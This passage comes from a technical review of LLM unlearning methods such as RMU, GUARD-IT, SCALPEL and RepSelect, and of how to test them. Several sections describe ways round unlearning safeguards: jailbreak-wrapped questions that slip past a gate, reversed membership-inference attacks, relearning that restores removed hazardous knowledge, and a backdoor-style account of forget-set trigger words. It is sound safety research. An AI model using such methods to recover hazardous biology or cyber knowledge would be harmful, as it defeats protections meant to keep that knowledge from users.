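The matrix should give zero for retained questions and a fixed vector r for forget-set questions. The vector r is the average activation when the memorised answer is appended to each forget-set question, minus the average when an "I don't know" reply is appended instead. A negative α therefore moves the activation away from answering and toward abstaining.

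M is the product of two factors. The first, a projection P, keeps only the directions in which retain-set activations are close to zero. The second maps what remains of the forget-set activations onto r, using a formula for the best fit with a penalty λ on large entries. Both factors are computed directly from recorded activations, without gradient steps.

The result simplifies further than the paper takes it. Every forget-set question has the same target r, so M reduces to r times a single row vector w, and the update becomes

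$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha\,(w\cdot h_*)\,r$$

The correction always points along r, but its size depends on the prompt. w acts as a gate that outputs a score instead of a yes or no.

Suppose the third entry is zero in every retained activation. P turns the retained activation (3, 4, 0) into zero and the forget-set activation (1, 2, 2) into (0, 0, 2). With this one forget-set question and λ at 1, w is (0, 0, 0.4), so the forget-set question scores 0.8 and the retained question scores 0. A harmless question that wasn't in the sample, with activation (3, 4, 0.5), would score 0.2 and receive a quarter of the push that the forget-set question gets.

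The protection of retained questions, which Zhai and colleagues describe as holding by construction, covers only the prompts they measured. It is also approximate, because P keeps a fixed share of all directions, those in which retained activations are smallest, even if those activations are not zero. The developer has to tune that share as well as λ, α and the set of layers. Steering several layers adds another approximation, because Nullify computes each layer's matrix from the unmodified model, but at run time the corrections at earlier layers have already changed the activations that later layers receive.

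On the 10% split of TOFU with Llama-2-7B, Nullify reportedly achieved higher forget quality and utility than every method it was tested against, and took the least computing time. The tests included LUNAR and NPO but not RMU or any run-time method besides Nullify itself, so they don't show how Nullify compares with GUARD-IT.

### Filtering out features of one person

Nullify searches for forget-set information in directions where retained activations vary little. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, used measurements to explain why such information is hard to find. A sparse autoencoder, a common tool for splitting an activation into meaningful parts, encodes the activation as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number measures how strongly one feature is present. Each feature has its own direction, and the sum of these directions, weighted by the numbers,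 approximates the activation.

Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding activations accurately. If an activation is a sum of unrelated components, the rebuilding loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rebuild}} = \sum_j E_j\,(1-C_j)$$

where $E_j$ is the energy of component j (its average squared length) and $C_j$ is the share of it that the autoencoder captures. A component with little energy earns little reward.

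At the fourth layer from the end of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Zehavi and colleagues found the three directions in which background activations vary most. They removed these from the forget-set activations and found the three strongest directions in what remained. The background directions had about 329 times as much energy as the other three. At that ratio, capturing an extra 0.3% of the background energy lowers the loss as much as capturing all the energy in the other three, so learning features for one person does little to lower an ordinary autoencoder's loss.

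The figure doesn't cleanly measure how small personal information is, because what remains after removing three directions still contains other background, and a few activations with very large norms could account for much of the background's energy. However, the researchers report that the gap is far larger than with a random split of the same data.

Their method, SCALPEL, adds a second reward. They rewrite each forget-set author's material in many ways, as biographies, paraphrases and translations into other languages and back, while keeping the names and dates fixed. Training then pushes the encodings of one author's texts toward each other and away from those of retained texts:

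$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} = -\log\frac{A^{+}}{A^{+}+A^{-}}$$

$A^{+}$ is the total similarity to tokens from the same author, and $A^{-}$ is the total similarity to background tokens. The loss is 0.29 when $A^{+} = 3$ and $A^{-} = 1$, and 1.39 when the two values are swapped.

SCALPEL then scores each feature by its average strength on an author's texts divided by its average strength on background texts. It selects the set S of high-scoring features and subtracts them at run time:

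$$h' = h - \alpha\sum_{q\in S} z_q(h)\,d_q$$

Here $z_q(h)$ is the strength of feature q and $d_q$ is its direction, converted back to the activation's original scale. This requires no separate gate, because a feature absent from an input has strength zero. Subtracting from the original activation also works better than substituting the autoencoder's rebuilt version, which did damage even with no feature removed.

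For the five best features per author, the average score rose from 1.9 with an ordinary autoencoder to 24.5 with SCALPEL. On the 10% split of TOFU, SCALPEL balanced forgetting and utility much better than the ordinary autoencoder did, and was competitive with RMU and gradient difference. The comparison used 25 tuning trials for each method on each model and five seeds, but it fixed the layer at the fourth from the end for every representation-based method, including RMU. Zehavi and colleagues don't claim that this layer is best, and RMU might have done better at another.

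SCALPEL takes more work than GUARD-IT. The developer must rewrite the texts with a second model, train an autoencoder, and run its encoder whenever the main model is in use. The largest model tested had about 2 billion parameters.

### What run-time methods cannot do

ECO, GUARD-IT, Nullify and SCALPEL all leave the knowledge in the weights. Anyone who has the weights can recover the original model by running it without the perturbation. These methods therefore make sense only when a developer runs the model on its own servers and users see only the output. Turani and colleagues accept this and describe GUARD-IT as a complement to changing the weights when a developer plans to release them. They add that the stored vectors also need protecting, since they come from the data that the model is supposed to forget.

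Even on the developer's own servers, the result depends on the gate opening for forget-set questions. GUARD-IT's gate opened for 86% of those that were plainly worded, so about one in seven went to the unmodified model. When Turani and colleagues wrapped the questions in seven kinds of jailbreak prompt, the figure fell to 74%, though the answers still overlapped less with the correct ones than they did with the gate off (0.37 against 0.63). The gate opened for 1% of unrelated inputs. Lowering its threshold of 0.55 would catch more forget-set questions but disturb more harmless ones.

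The perturbation can also reveal what the developer removed. Turani and colleagues ran five attacks that use the model's loss to guess whether a text was in its training data. Before unlearning, the attacks were almost always right. With GUARD-IT, four of them scored about 0.25, where random guessing scores 0.5, because the rotation gives the removed texts a higher loss than texts the model never saw. An attacker who knows this can reverse the attacks' predictions and score about 0.75.

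## Checking what else the model has lost

A steady MMLU average can hide large losses in a few subjects. RMU lowers Zephyr's average by about one point. That could be a one-point drop in every subject, which few users would notice, or a drop from 54% to chance in two subjects, which would make the model useless to a student of either.

### The nearest subjects

Li and colleagues looked at four MMLU subjects close to their forget set. After RMU, Zephyr kept its accuracy in college biology and college computer science but lost much of it in virology and computer security. The damage is heavy in the subjects closest to the forget set but barely changes the MMLU average.

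Li and colleagues wanted unlearning to remove knowledge of expert-level topics, such as methods for reconstructing viruses, but preserve general biology and general computer security. Because MMLU's virology questions are introductory, Li and colleagues count both losses as unlearning too much.

They blame the retain set. Hardly any of its Wikipedia articles cover harmless virology, so the training data don't separate what the model should forget from what it should keep.

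Developers can reduce the effect of this loss by giving the original model to approved users, such as virology researchers and security professionals, and the unlearned one to everyone else. Li and colleagues suggest this for models offered through an API. The developer then has to verify who its users are and what they intend.

### Forgetting economics, law and physics

Dang and colleagues used Adaptive RMU to remove economics, law and physics, which are broader targets than hazardous biology. These targets cover six of MMLU's 57 subjects: high-school microeconomics and macroeconomics, international and professional law, and high-school and college physics. The retain set was again Wikipedia. The table gives percent accuracy at some of the layers they tried on Zephyr.

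| Target layer | Economics | Law | Physics | The other 51 subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 58.0 | 55.6 | 38.5 | 58.9 |
| 6 | 23.4 | 24.5 | 27.2 | 45.2 |
| 7 | 27.0 | 26.4 | 23.8 | 39.4 |
| 19 | 54.4 | 54.4 | 26.9 | 57.7 |
| 21 | 21.4 | 24.6 | 21.6 | 30.3 |

At layer 7, the mean score on the 51 subjects that the model was supposed to keep fell by 19.5 points. If an average subject falls all the way to chance, that mean drops by about two thirds of a point, so it would take 29 such subjects to produce the loss. The damage must have spread well beyond close neighbours such as econometrics, jurisprudence and conceptual physics.

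Choosing a different layer doesn't solve the problem either. Eight of the 29 layers brought all three targets below 30%, but even layer 6, which did the least harm among them, lowered scores in the other subjects by 13.7 points. Layer 19 lowered those scores by only 1.2 points and removed most of the model's margin over chance in physics, but it barely affected economics and law.

Removing hazardous knowledge lowered MMLU scores far less than removing economics or law did. Texts on economics and law are probably more like ordinary prose than virology papers are, which would make it harder to change the trained layers' activations on those texts without also changing them on ordinary prose. The strength may also have been wrong for these topics, since Dang and colleagues didn't retune it. Either way, a small MMLU loss on WMDP is weak evidence that removing another subject will also cause a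 small loss.

### Which texts to keep

Li and colleagues collected two sets of neighbouring texts to use as retain data, to help the model keep related knowledge. One contains general biology papers, excluding the forget-set papers and any that matched certain keywords. The other contains GitHub passages found with a different list of search terms. In practice, RMU worked better when the retain texts were clearly different from the forget texts, so they went back to Wikipedia and released the two sets for others to use.

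Dang and colleagues used these sets in the sweep where Adaptive RMU forgot almost no biology at most layers. The exceptions were layers 6, 8 and 10:

| Target layer | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 63.7 | 43.5 | 58.1 |
| 6 | 28.1 | 24.6 | 30.1 |
| 7 | 62.6 | 33.3 | 57.6 |
| 8 | 49.9 | 33.9 | 38.3 |
| 9 | 64.2 | 40.8 | 57.6 |
| 10 | 29.6 | 25.1 | 29.3 |

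MMLU scores may have collapsed at layers 6 and 10 because the biology papers and GitHub passages replaced Wikipedia in the retain set instead of being added to it. Without general text in that set, the loss does not penalise changes in how the model processes history or law. A mixture of general and neighbouring texts would test the remedy better.

The failure at the other layers isn't inevitable, since Fang and colleagues got ordinary RMU to forget with retain texts of this type, though MMLU scores fell more than they did with Wikipedia. Methods that perturb only selected entries of an activation are meant to address the same problem, with mixed results so far.

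### Does word overlap explain it?

Dang and colleagues suggest that the forget and retain texts have too many words in common. They measured this with an overlap score. For a retain text of k tokens, the score is the share of its n-token sequences that also occur in a forget text, averaged over the forget texts:

$$\text{overlap}(x_r)=\frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{x_f\in D_f}\frac{1}{k-n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-n+1}\mathbb{1}\left[\,x_{r,\,i:i+n-1}\in x_f\right]$$

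Here $D_f$ is the set of forget texts, and the last factor is 1 if the sequence starting at token i occurs in $x_f$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose the retain text is "the virus enters the cell" and the only forget text is "the virus leaves the host". Three of the five single words (60%) match, "the" twice and "virus" once. One of the four pairs (25%) matches.

On samples of 1,000 documents from each set, the average overlap in biology was 20.8% for single tokens and 5.5% for pairs. In cybersecurity it was 27.5% and 12.3%.

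These figures don't establish the cause. Dang and colleagues give no score for Wikipedia against the same forget texts, so it's unclear whether 20.8% is high. It may well not be, because half a dozen words such as "the", "of" and "and" make up about a fifth of ordinary English prose, so almost any two long English texts would have a similar score.

The results at layer 7 also contradict the overlap explanation. Cybersecurity has the higher overlap, so it should have been harder to forget, but its accuracy fell by 10 points while biology's fell by one. Overlap can't explain why layers 6 and 10 behaved so differently from layers 7 and 9 either, because it is the same whichever layer is the target.

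I still think similarity between the two sets is part of the problem, because Li and colleagues ran into the same difficulty, but the relevant similarity is between activations rather than words. A better way to measure it would be to train a simple classifier to separate forget-set from retain-set activations just below the trained layers, once with Wikipedia as the retain set and once with the neighbouring texts. If the classifier does much worse on the neighbouring texts, the trained layers have less information for distinguishing the two sets. Lowering the retain weight in the same experiment would show how much of the failure comes from too strong a penalty.

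### Harmless questions that contain a forgotten word

A model can also keep its knowledge of a subject but fail when a question about it mentions something from the forget set. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, which shares several authors with the Adaptive RMU paper, measures this with altered MMLU questions. The researchers replaced one wrong answer in each question with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the biology forget set, and left the question and the right answer unchanged. One anatomy question now lists the virus among the possible effects of a compressed facial nerve.

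The alteration should make the questions easier, if anything, because a virus is obviously not a type of paralysis. The original Zephyr's accuracy rose from 58.4% on ordinary MMLU to 59.8% on the altered questions. But accuracy fell from 56.8% to 47.3% with RMU, and from 56.7% to 43.3% with Adaptive RMU.

The problem also affects output-level methods, which often did worse than methods that perturb activations. NPO scored 29.4% with one retain loss and 43.2% with another, though it scored about 56% on ordinary MMLU with both.

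Standard benchmarks do not detect this. The same RMU model scored within a point of the original on eight other tests, which covered truthfulness, toxic language, common sense, school science and reading comprehension. It also handled other changes to the wording about as well as before. When the researchers attacked MMLU questions with misspellings or synonyms, RMU scored 1.4 to 3.1 points below the original model, close to the gap of 1.6 points on unaltered questions. A gradient-based search for damaging tokens widened the gap to 6.7 points.

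Only some words from the forget set do this. The researchers ranked two-token phrases by how closely their meaning matched the document they came from, and the closest matches did the most harm. Longer phrases did more harm, with RMU's accuracy falling from 52.7% with the best-matching two-token phrases to 48.3% with four tokens, 44.6% with eight and 41.8% with 16.

### The backdoor account

The paper compares unlearning to a backdoor attack, in which someone secretly trains a model to misbehave whenever a certain trigger appears in its input. In RMU, the forget set corresponds to the poisoned training data, its typical words to the triggers, and the target vector c·u to the misbehaviour. The model learns this association even though nobody intends it to, and the triggers then work in anatomy questions as well as in questions about viruses. On this account, the retain loss is a weak defence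 because ordinary Wikipedia text seldom contains the triggers.

This fits both the earlier picture of the trained layers as a switch and the order in which a model processes text. The virus name can affect only the tokens after it, but the model picks a letter at the word "Answer:", which comes after all four options.

The paper's mathematical version is less convincing. It assumes that a forgotten word adds random noise ε with an average of zero to the activations of a harmless question. Under the same straight-line approximation that Dang and colleagues used for RMU, the output then shifts by a random amount whose variance grows with the variance of ε. But a backdoor should push activations consistently toward c·u, so the average push would not be zero.

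As evidence for the assumption, the researchers plot the shifts at layer 7 along the two directions in which they vary most, and the plots are centred near zero. But the standard method for finding these directions, principal component analysis, subtracts the average shift first. Unless the researchers skipped that step, the plots would be centred on zero however large the average shift was. Measuring the cosine between the shift and u would help distinguish a small average shift from a large one that had been subtracted.

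When the researchers targeted layer 7, accuracy on the altered questions fell as c rose, and in Adaptive RMU it fell as β rose. This is another reason to prefer the smallest perturbation that works. Since later layers need a larger c, the researchers also recommend targeting early ones, but this is an extrapolation, because they varied the strength only at layer 7. A larger c may be no more disruptive at a later layer if the activations there are also larger. For example, a vector of length 200 added to activations of length 40 has the same relative size as one of length 10 added to activations of length 2.

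### The random steering vector

The same experiments include a variant called RSV (random steering vector), which replaces the concept vector in RAd's target with a random vector.

The researchers draw that vector from a normal distribution, so it can point in any direction, unlike RMU's u. With c at 10, RSV brought average WMDP accuracy to 28.4% and left MMLU at 56.6%, nearly the same as RMU's 28.2% and 56.8%. This is further evidence that forgetting doesn't depend on the narrow cone of directions RMU draws from.

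Accuracy on the altered questions was 48.8%, a little better than RMU's. A single run can't show whether this difference is real.

### Adding noise to the retain activations

The proposed remedy is random noise augmentation (RNA). At each training step, the frozen copy of the model processes the retain text, and RNA adds a new random noise vector δ to its activations at one layer. The model being trained then has to match these noisy activations instead of the clean ones. This requires no extra pass through the model. RNA is meant to make the model less sensitive to the small disturbances that a stray forget-set word causes.

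The table shows percent accuracy on Zephyr without and with the noise.

| Method | WMDP | MMLU | MMLU with the virus name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.4 | 58.4 | 59.8 |
| RMU | 28.2 → 29.8 | 56.8 → 56.9 | 47.3 → 52.3 |
| Adaptive RMU | 28.6 → 30.0 | 56.7 → 56.4 | 43.3 → 56.6 |
| RSV | 28.4 → 29.6 | 56.6 → 57.1 | 48.8 → 56.4 |

RNA recovers about 40% of the performance lost on the altered questions with RMU, 81% with Adaptive RMU and 69% with RSV. The paper's text gives 34%, 82% and 83%, which don't quite follow from its table.

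It is hard to say why this works. If δ has variance ν in each of its d entries, the average retain loss for one activation is

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\lVert h_\ell - (h_\ell^{\text{frozen}}+\delta)\rVert^2 = \lVert h_\ell - h_\ell^{\text{frozen}}\rVert^2 + \nu d$$

The last term is a constant, so on average RNA trains these three methods toward the same activations as before. Any benefit has to come from the randomness it adds to individual steps. That randomness is large, since by the paper's formula the noise that worked best for RMU has a length of about 11, which is longer than the target vector.

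The noise might weaken the unlearning. It enlarges the gradient estimate that an Adam-type optimiser divides by, so the forget loss moves the weights less. WMDP accuracy did rise by 1.2 to 1.6 points for all three methods. However, with dropout (randomly zeroing some numbers during training), Adaptive RMU scored 29.4% on WMDP, almost as high as with RNA, but only 40.4% on the altered questions. So weaker forgetting is probably not the whole explanation.

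The theoretical guarantee doesn't help much. It assumes that the finished model has noise in its own activations, whereas RNA puts noise only in the frozen copy's, and only during training. The paper also claims that RNA cancels the effect of a forgotten word with high probability, but its own theorem limits that probability to one half. If the noise and the forgotten word have equal variance and the model is equally sensitive in both cases, the printed formula gives 35%. (Its last step adds two lengths where it should add their squares and take the root, and the corrected figure is 30%.)

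The researchers tried ten noise levels for each method and report the best. This favours RNA somewhat, but is unlikely to account for 13 points. RNA stopped helping RMU on longer phrases, where accuracy fell from 48.3% to 47.5% at four tokens and from 44.6% to 42.8% at eight. For RSV, the gain shrank from 3.4 points at two tokens to 0.5 at sixteen. Adaptive RMU gained more than 5 points at two and four tokens, but the printed RNA scores for eight and sixteen tokens are identical to those for two and four, which looks like a copying error. RNA seems worth trying with Adaptive RMU or RSV, as long as the developer checks it on phrases that were not used to choose the noise level.

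### Tests to run besides MMLU

Subjects close to the forget set can be tested first, because the data already exist. The closest MMLU subjects, and the largest acceptable loss in each, should be chosen before training. For hazardous biology, the subjects might be virology, medical genetics, anatomy and college biology. The results should include each subject's score and highlight the worst one, as well as giving the average. MMLU has about 280 questions per subject, so a single score has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, which can hide a moderate loss. Comparing the original and unlearned models question by question can help detect it. If 30 answers change from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 7 points, but chance alone would rarely produce such an uneven split.

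An evaluator can test how the model handles harmless questions containing forget-set words by repeating the substitution in MMLU and adding a control that the published test lacks. The control is a second copy of the questions in which the replaced answer is an equally out-of-place term from outside the forget set, such as the name of a mineral. The difference in scores between the two copies isolates the effect of the forgotten word. The test should use a few dozen terms and some longer phrases, because one virus name may not be typical. It should also include some questions people would ask, such as how the pandemic affected restaurant jobs. Evaluators should run the test while choosing c or β, since a stronger perturbation makes the failure worse, and hold back some terms for the final evaluation.

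Open-ended writing should be tested separately, because a model can rank the right letter first on MMLU and still produce only line breaks, or refuse, when asked for a paragraph. The published evidence is reassuring for topics far from the forget set. RMU lowered Zephyr's score by at most 1.5 points on school mathematics problems where it wrote out its reasoning, and by 0.23 on MT-Bench. Neither test focuses on topics close to the forget set, where damage is most likely. A developer could ask the original and unlearned models to explain a vaccination schedule to a worried parent, or to write a password policy for a small company, and have graders compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Counting empty, repetitive and refused answers separately would show how the unlearned model fails.

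Mentioning a pathogen once could also affect the rest of a long conversation, because a transformer's later tokens can draw on the perturbed activations of earlier ones. MT-Bench has more than one turn, but it isn't designed to touch a forgotten topic and then move on. To test this, the developer can use a format suggested by the random-perturbations experiments, placing several questions and answers from the forget set before an unrelated question, with harmless questions and answers in the same place as the control. The developer can then insert 1, 5 or 20 ordinary exchanges before the final question to see whether accuracy recovers with distance or whether a single mention could keep degrading answers on other topics.

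## Checking whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden

A model that gets a quarter of the WMDP questions right may have lost the knowledge. It may also still hold the knowledge and be unable to use it on questions in that form. This makes little difference to a company that keeps the model on its own servers and a great deal to one that publishes the weights. The tests below run roughly from weakest to strongest:

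| Test | What the tester needs | What a good result rules out | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-choice accuracy | Scores for the four letters | The model picks the right option in the usual format | It can write the answer in its own words |
| Reworded and open questions | The model's replies | The forgetting covers only one format or wording | The answer is in the activations but doesn't reach the output |
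| Linear probes | Activations | A simple classifier can read the answer from the activations | A better decoder can read it, or the weights store it without using it |
| Comparison with an oracle | Outputs of both models | The outputs differ detectably from those of a model that never learned the facts | The weights still store the facts |
| Relearning, with an oracle as control | Weights of both models | The facts come back faster than a new model learns them | Some untried kind of training brings them back |

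Four-choice questions can also make a model look more knowledgeable than it is, because patterns in the options sometimes reveal the answer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) therefore built one subset of the WMDP biology questions that resists such shortcuts and another in which the model has to complete a sentence.

### The 2024 case for removal

Li and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer of RMU models of two sizes to predict from the activations which of four options was right. They trained the probes on half of the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was only slightly above chance at every layer. They conclude that RMU changes the model substantially and doesn't just mask the information.

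The probes may have been too weak to support that conclusion. Zephyr's activations have 4,096 entries, so a four-way probe has more than 16,000 weights, but half of the biology questions provide only about 636 examples. Such a probe can fit accidental patterns in its examples and then fail on new questions, even if the activations still contain the answers. Running the same probe on the original model is the necessary control. If it succeeds there and fails after unlearning, the unlearning caused the failure.

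Li and colleagues write that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because training changes only three layers. To test this, they applied RMU to Mistral-7B, the model from which Zephyr was developed, and then trained it further on the cybersecurity forget set. Its accuracy on the cybersecurity questions recovered. They accept that RMU doesn't protect a model whose weights are public.

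This result is limited because the experiment used CUT, the version before RMU, and covered only cybersecurity. Any model trained on the forget set also learns cybersecurity from it, so some of the recovered accuracy may have been new learning. Separating new learning from recovered knowledge would require a comparison with a model that never had the knowledge and was trained on the same texts.

### How a probe can fail while the weights keep the knowledge

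A probe detects only what a model computes for a given input, so it can miss a fact that is stored in the weights. Suppose a neuron in layer 12 has input weights (0, 0, 1) and output weights that add the answer to the residual stream. In the running example, the original activation for the question is (1, 2, 2), so the neuron's input is 2 and it fires. After RMU, the activation is c·u, or (3.9, 5.2, 0), so the neuron's input is zero and the answer does not appear in any later activation. A probe finds nothing at any layer, even though the neuron's weights are unchanged.

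Like this neuron, most of an RMU model is not trained during unlearning. Based on the dimensions of the architecture, the released code trains about 176 million of Zephyr's weights, or 2.4% of the total.

If the original Zephyr were given a pathogen question and the activations of all its tokens after layer 7 were copied into the RMU model at the same place, the RMU model would have to give the original answer, because every later layer is identical in the two models. Whatever those layers contribute to the answer is therefore still in the weights. So probes can fail even when the model still stores nearly all of the knowledge. Copying activations isn't a practical way to get the answer, since it requires the original model.

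The same argument applies to any method that trains only a few layers, and even more strongly to run-time methods, which change no weights.

### Why matching an oracle is not enough

Even a perfect match with an oracle's outputs may not show whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training a model directly toward the oracle's outputs.

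In one experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a small model (100 million parameters) on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and an oracle on the English alone. They then trained the first model until its output probabilities were almost the same as the oracle's on both languages, and gave a fresh model with random weights the same training. All three models now behaved alike, but when trained on Korean text, the model that had once known Korean learned it much faster than the other two. The fresh model learned at about the oracle's pace. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment, where the skills to keep were addition and subtraction and the skills to forget were multiplication and division.

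A perfect score on an output comparison therefore can't show that any knowledge has been removed from the weights. This limits what TOFU can establish, even about methods with high forget quality such as TULIP. The comparison may still be enough for a developer whose users see only outputs.

### What a relearning test should measure

As Lee and colleagues note, researchers have repeatedly found that knowledge which unlearning appeared to remove comes back after a little further training.

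Any model can learn biology from biology texts, so the final score after retraining is weak evidence by itself of whether the knowledge was gone or only hidden. One solution is to compare how fast the unlearned model learns the material with how fast a model that never saw it does. Another is to keep the answers out of the retraining texts. If a model retrained on one set of facts also improves on a different set, some of the second set was probably still in the weights, although part of the gain could come from getting used to the subject and the style.

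The result also depends on the retraining settings, and testing only one can make a model look safer than it is. Lee and colleagues tried several learning rates and reported the one that recovered the most knowledge, which is the right choice if the worry is a determined adversary.

### RepSelect's account of why unlearning comes undone

In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) argue that existing methods change the wrong part of a model's internal space. They report that the directions in which forget-set activations vary most also account for much of the variation in retain-set activations, so unlearning along them harms general ability. Further training on similar texts mostly changes the weights along the same directions, so it overwrites the unlearning.

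To support the second claim, Sondej and colleagues measured how much of each weight change in Llama-3.1-8B fell along the 50 strongest directions out of several hundred. The share was 34% for ordinary retraining on the forget set, between 33% and 41% for four unlearning methods, and about 6% for RepSelect, as expected of a method built to avoid those directions. They left RMU out of the layer-by-layer comparison because it modifies only a single layer, so applying the diagnosis to RMU, the best-known method of perturbing activations, is an extrapolation.

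Sondej and colleagues' evidence for the first claim is mixed. In layer 10 of Llama, the ten strongest directions account for 19.3% of the variation in forget-set activations and 4.5% of the variation in retain-set activations. Directions 300 to 400 account for 5.0% and 3.6%. On average, each of the strongest directions carries about 12 times as much retain-set variation as each of the weaker ones, so a change along it should do more damage. But the strongest directions also have the highest ratio of forget-set to retain-set variation, at 4.3 against 1.4 for the weaker ones. They take the falling ratio to mean that the weaker directions are more specific to the forget set, but a lower ratio means those directions are less specific to it.

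In Llama-3.2-3B, the forget texts that most activate one strong direction are general statements about anthrax, while those that most activate one weak direction name a particular rotavirus strain. In the larger Qwen3-8B, though, the texts for one weak direction include the statement that *Bordetella pertussis* is a bacterium, which isn't an obscure fact.

The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Sondej and colleagues restricted the unlearning update to one band of directions at a time. Updates along weaker directions generally lowered the answer probability further than updates along stronger ones, and relearning restored less of it. The exception was Qwen3.5-9B on animal abuse, where updates along the stronger directions seemed to lower the probability more at first, but relearning restored more of it.

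### The procedure

RepSelect starts from gradient ascent on the model's outputs and filters the resulting weight change in the feed-forward parts of every layer. It has no target layer or target vector.

1. Train a small set of add-on weights on the forget set for one pass, so that the unwanted behaviour shows itself clearly. The add-on stays active during the next step, and the developer discards it afterwards.
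2. Run the forget set through the model once. For each feed-forward matrix, add up the gradients that would make the forget texts less probable, without applying them. Call the total G.
3. Use singular value decomposition to split G into components. Each one links an input direction to an output direction, and its singular value λ gives its strength. Keep the strongest 512.
4. Weaken the strong components. On the input side, multiply component i by $\lambda_{\min}/\lambda_i$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest of the 512 values. Do the same on the output side.
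5. Apply the filtered update once, and scale it up until it reaches a preset limit on damage.

Suppose G has three components with strengths 8, 4 and 2. Filtering one side multiplies them by 1/4, 1/2 and 1, which leaves all three at 2. Then filtering the other side by the same factors gives 0.5, 1 and 2, so the component that was weakest is now the strongest.

A better justification for this reversal than the claim about specificity is that dividing each component by how much the retain-set texts vary along it maximizes forgetting for a given amount of damage. If that variation is 16, 4 and 1 for the three components, the division gives exactly 0.5, 1 and 2. Even the direction most characteristic of the forget set can be a poor place to edit if editing along it does too much damage. Sondej and colleagues make this argument in their appendix and now recommend a variant based on it, which computes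 the components from the retain set and divides by the squares of their singular values. Their main results use the older version.

They also prove a result about relearning. If retraining changed a matrix in proportion to G, and unlearning had avoided the k strongest components completely, the share of the retraining that touches the unlearned part would be

$$\epsilon_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

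For strengths of 8, 4 and 2 and k = 2, the share is 4/84, or about 5%, so retraining would hardly disturb the edit. But the model could still relearn the same answer along the strong directions during retraining, and the theorem doesn't exclude that.

### What RepSelect was tested on

The tests cover three datasets of knowledge (WMDP biology, WMDP cybersecurity, and facts about ten famous people from the RWKU benchmark) and two of tendencies (replies that encourage cruelty to animals, and sycophantic replies). Sondej and colleagues avoided TOFU because facts that a model has only just learned in fine-tuning may be easier to remove permanently. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its weights for each token.

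The five rival methods were gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, RMU and UNDIAL. Each had 30 tuning trials per model and dataset to find the settings that gave the lowest answer probability after relearning. Training had to stop when the model's predictions on ordinary Wikipedia text had drifted by more than 0.01, measured as KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions agree. This limit is tight, since in a choice between two tokens, a shift in one token's probability from 50% to 43% is enough to reach it.

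The main measure is the geometric mean of the token probabilities for the correct answer. For a three-token answer with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2, it is 0.25. Each model was then trained for ten passes on related texts, and its score is the highest value the measure reached. For biology, the texts restated the facts behind half the questions, and the score came from the other half, so the texts didn't supply the answers.

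### RepSelect's results

After relearning, RepSelect's reduction in answer probability was 4 to 40 times as large as that of the best competing method in each of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, with a median of 10 times.

On WMDP biology with Llama, the original model reached an answer probability of 16.8%, the NPO model 14.8% and the RepSelect model 3.8%. The pattern was the same when the models wrote their own replies after relearning. The replies contained 28.3% of the words in the correct answer for the original model, 27.9% for RMU, 25.2% for NPO and 16.9% for RepSelect. MMLU accuracy fell by half a percentage point or less on all three models. RepSelect's scores also barely changed when Sondej and colleagues rounded the weights to 4 bits or put worked examples in the prompt. TULIP did badly with the 4-bit weights.

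The multiples exaggerate the difference in some cases because the divisor, the best rival's drop, was often tiny. On animal abuse, RepSelect lowered the answer probability by only about 13%. Sondej and colleagues point out that this compounds across tokens, so a particular 50-token reply becomes about a thousand times less likely (0.87 to the power of 50). But a user who wants a cruel reply could still get a different one from the model.

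The comparison with RMU gives little evidence about whether RMU's forgetting lasts. On Llama and WMDP biology, the answer probability with RMU was 15.9% before any relearning, compared with 16.0% for the original model. RMU had removed almost no knowledge within the limit on damage, so there was almost none for relearning to restore. RMU is also designed to remove a whole domain after training on papers, whereas the forget set here was short sentences restating the tested facts.

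Loosening the limit did not bring the other methods level with RepSelect. Sondej and colleagues repeated the biology test on Llama with limits up to 0.3, thirty times the original, and trained every method until it reached them. After relearning, the five other methods all still had answer probabilities above 11%, while RepSelect's fell to 0.5%. At the 0.3 limit, RepSelect also reduced MMLU accuracy from 71.3% to 49.4%, but at 0.03 it kept MMLU close to the original. The evaluation set-up evidently differs from the one used for the other MMLU scores.

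The competing methods were run with the settings that had worked best under the tight limit, so other settings may work better under the loose limits. For RMU, the search covered layers 6, 11 and 16 and values of c from 0.001 to 100, but did not vary the retain weight. Layer 6 did well on the closely related Llama-3-8B in the sweep by Dang and colleagues, so the search included at least one good layer.

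RMU did best in one case, Qwen on animal abuse, where its answer probability before relearning was 3.4%, compared with 9.0% for RepSelect and 12.8% for the original model. It kept that lead in a retraining test built around RepSelect's filter, but lost it under ordinary relearning, which was the harder test.

A larger gap in the evidence is the lack of an oracle, a Llama that had never read about these viruses, so nobody knows what answer probability such a model would have. If it would be 4%, RepSelect has come close to removing the knowledge, but if it would be 10%, RepSelect has trained the model to avoid the right answers, as KUDA seems to have done with the BBC news articles. The results are strong evidence that unlearning after training can resist relearning much better than the usual methods do, but they don't show that the knowledge is gone.

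### Filtering the training data

The obvious standard of comparison is a model whose developers removed the unwanted texts before training, because that model never acquired the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Their stronger filter discarded every document that contained at least two blocklisted biological terms, about 8% of documents in the main phase of training. A two-stage version, in which a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents, took less than 1% of the training compute.

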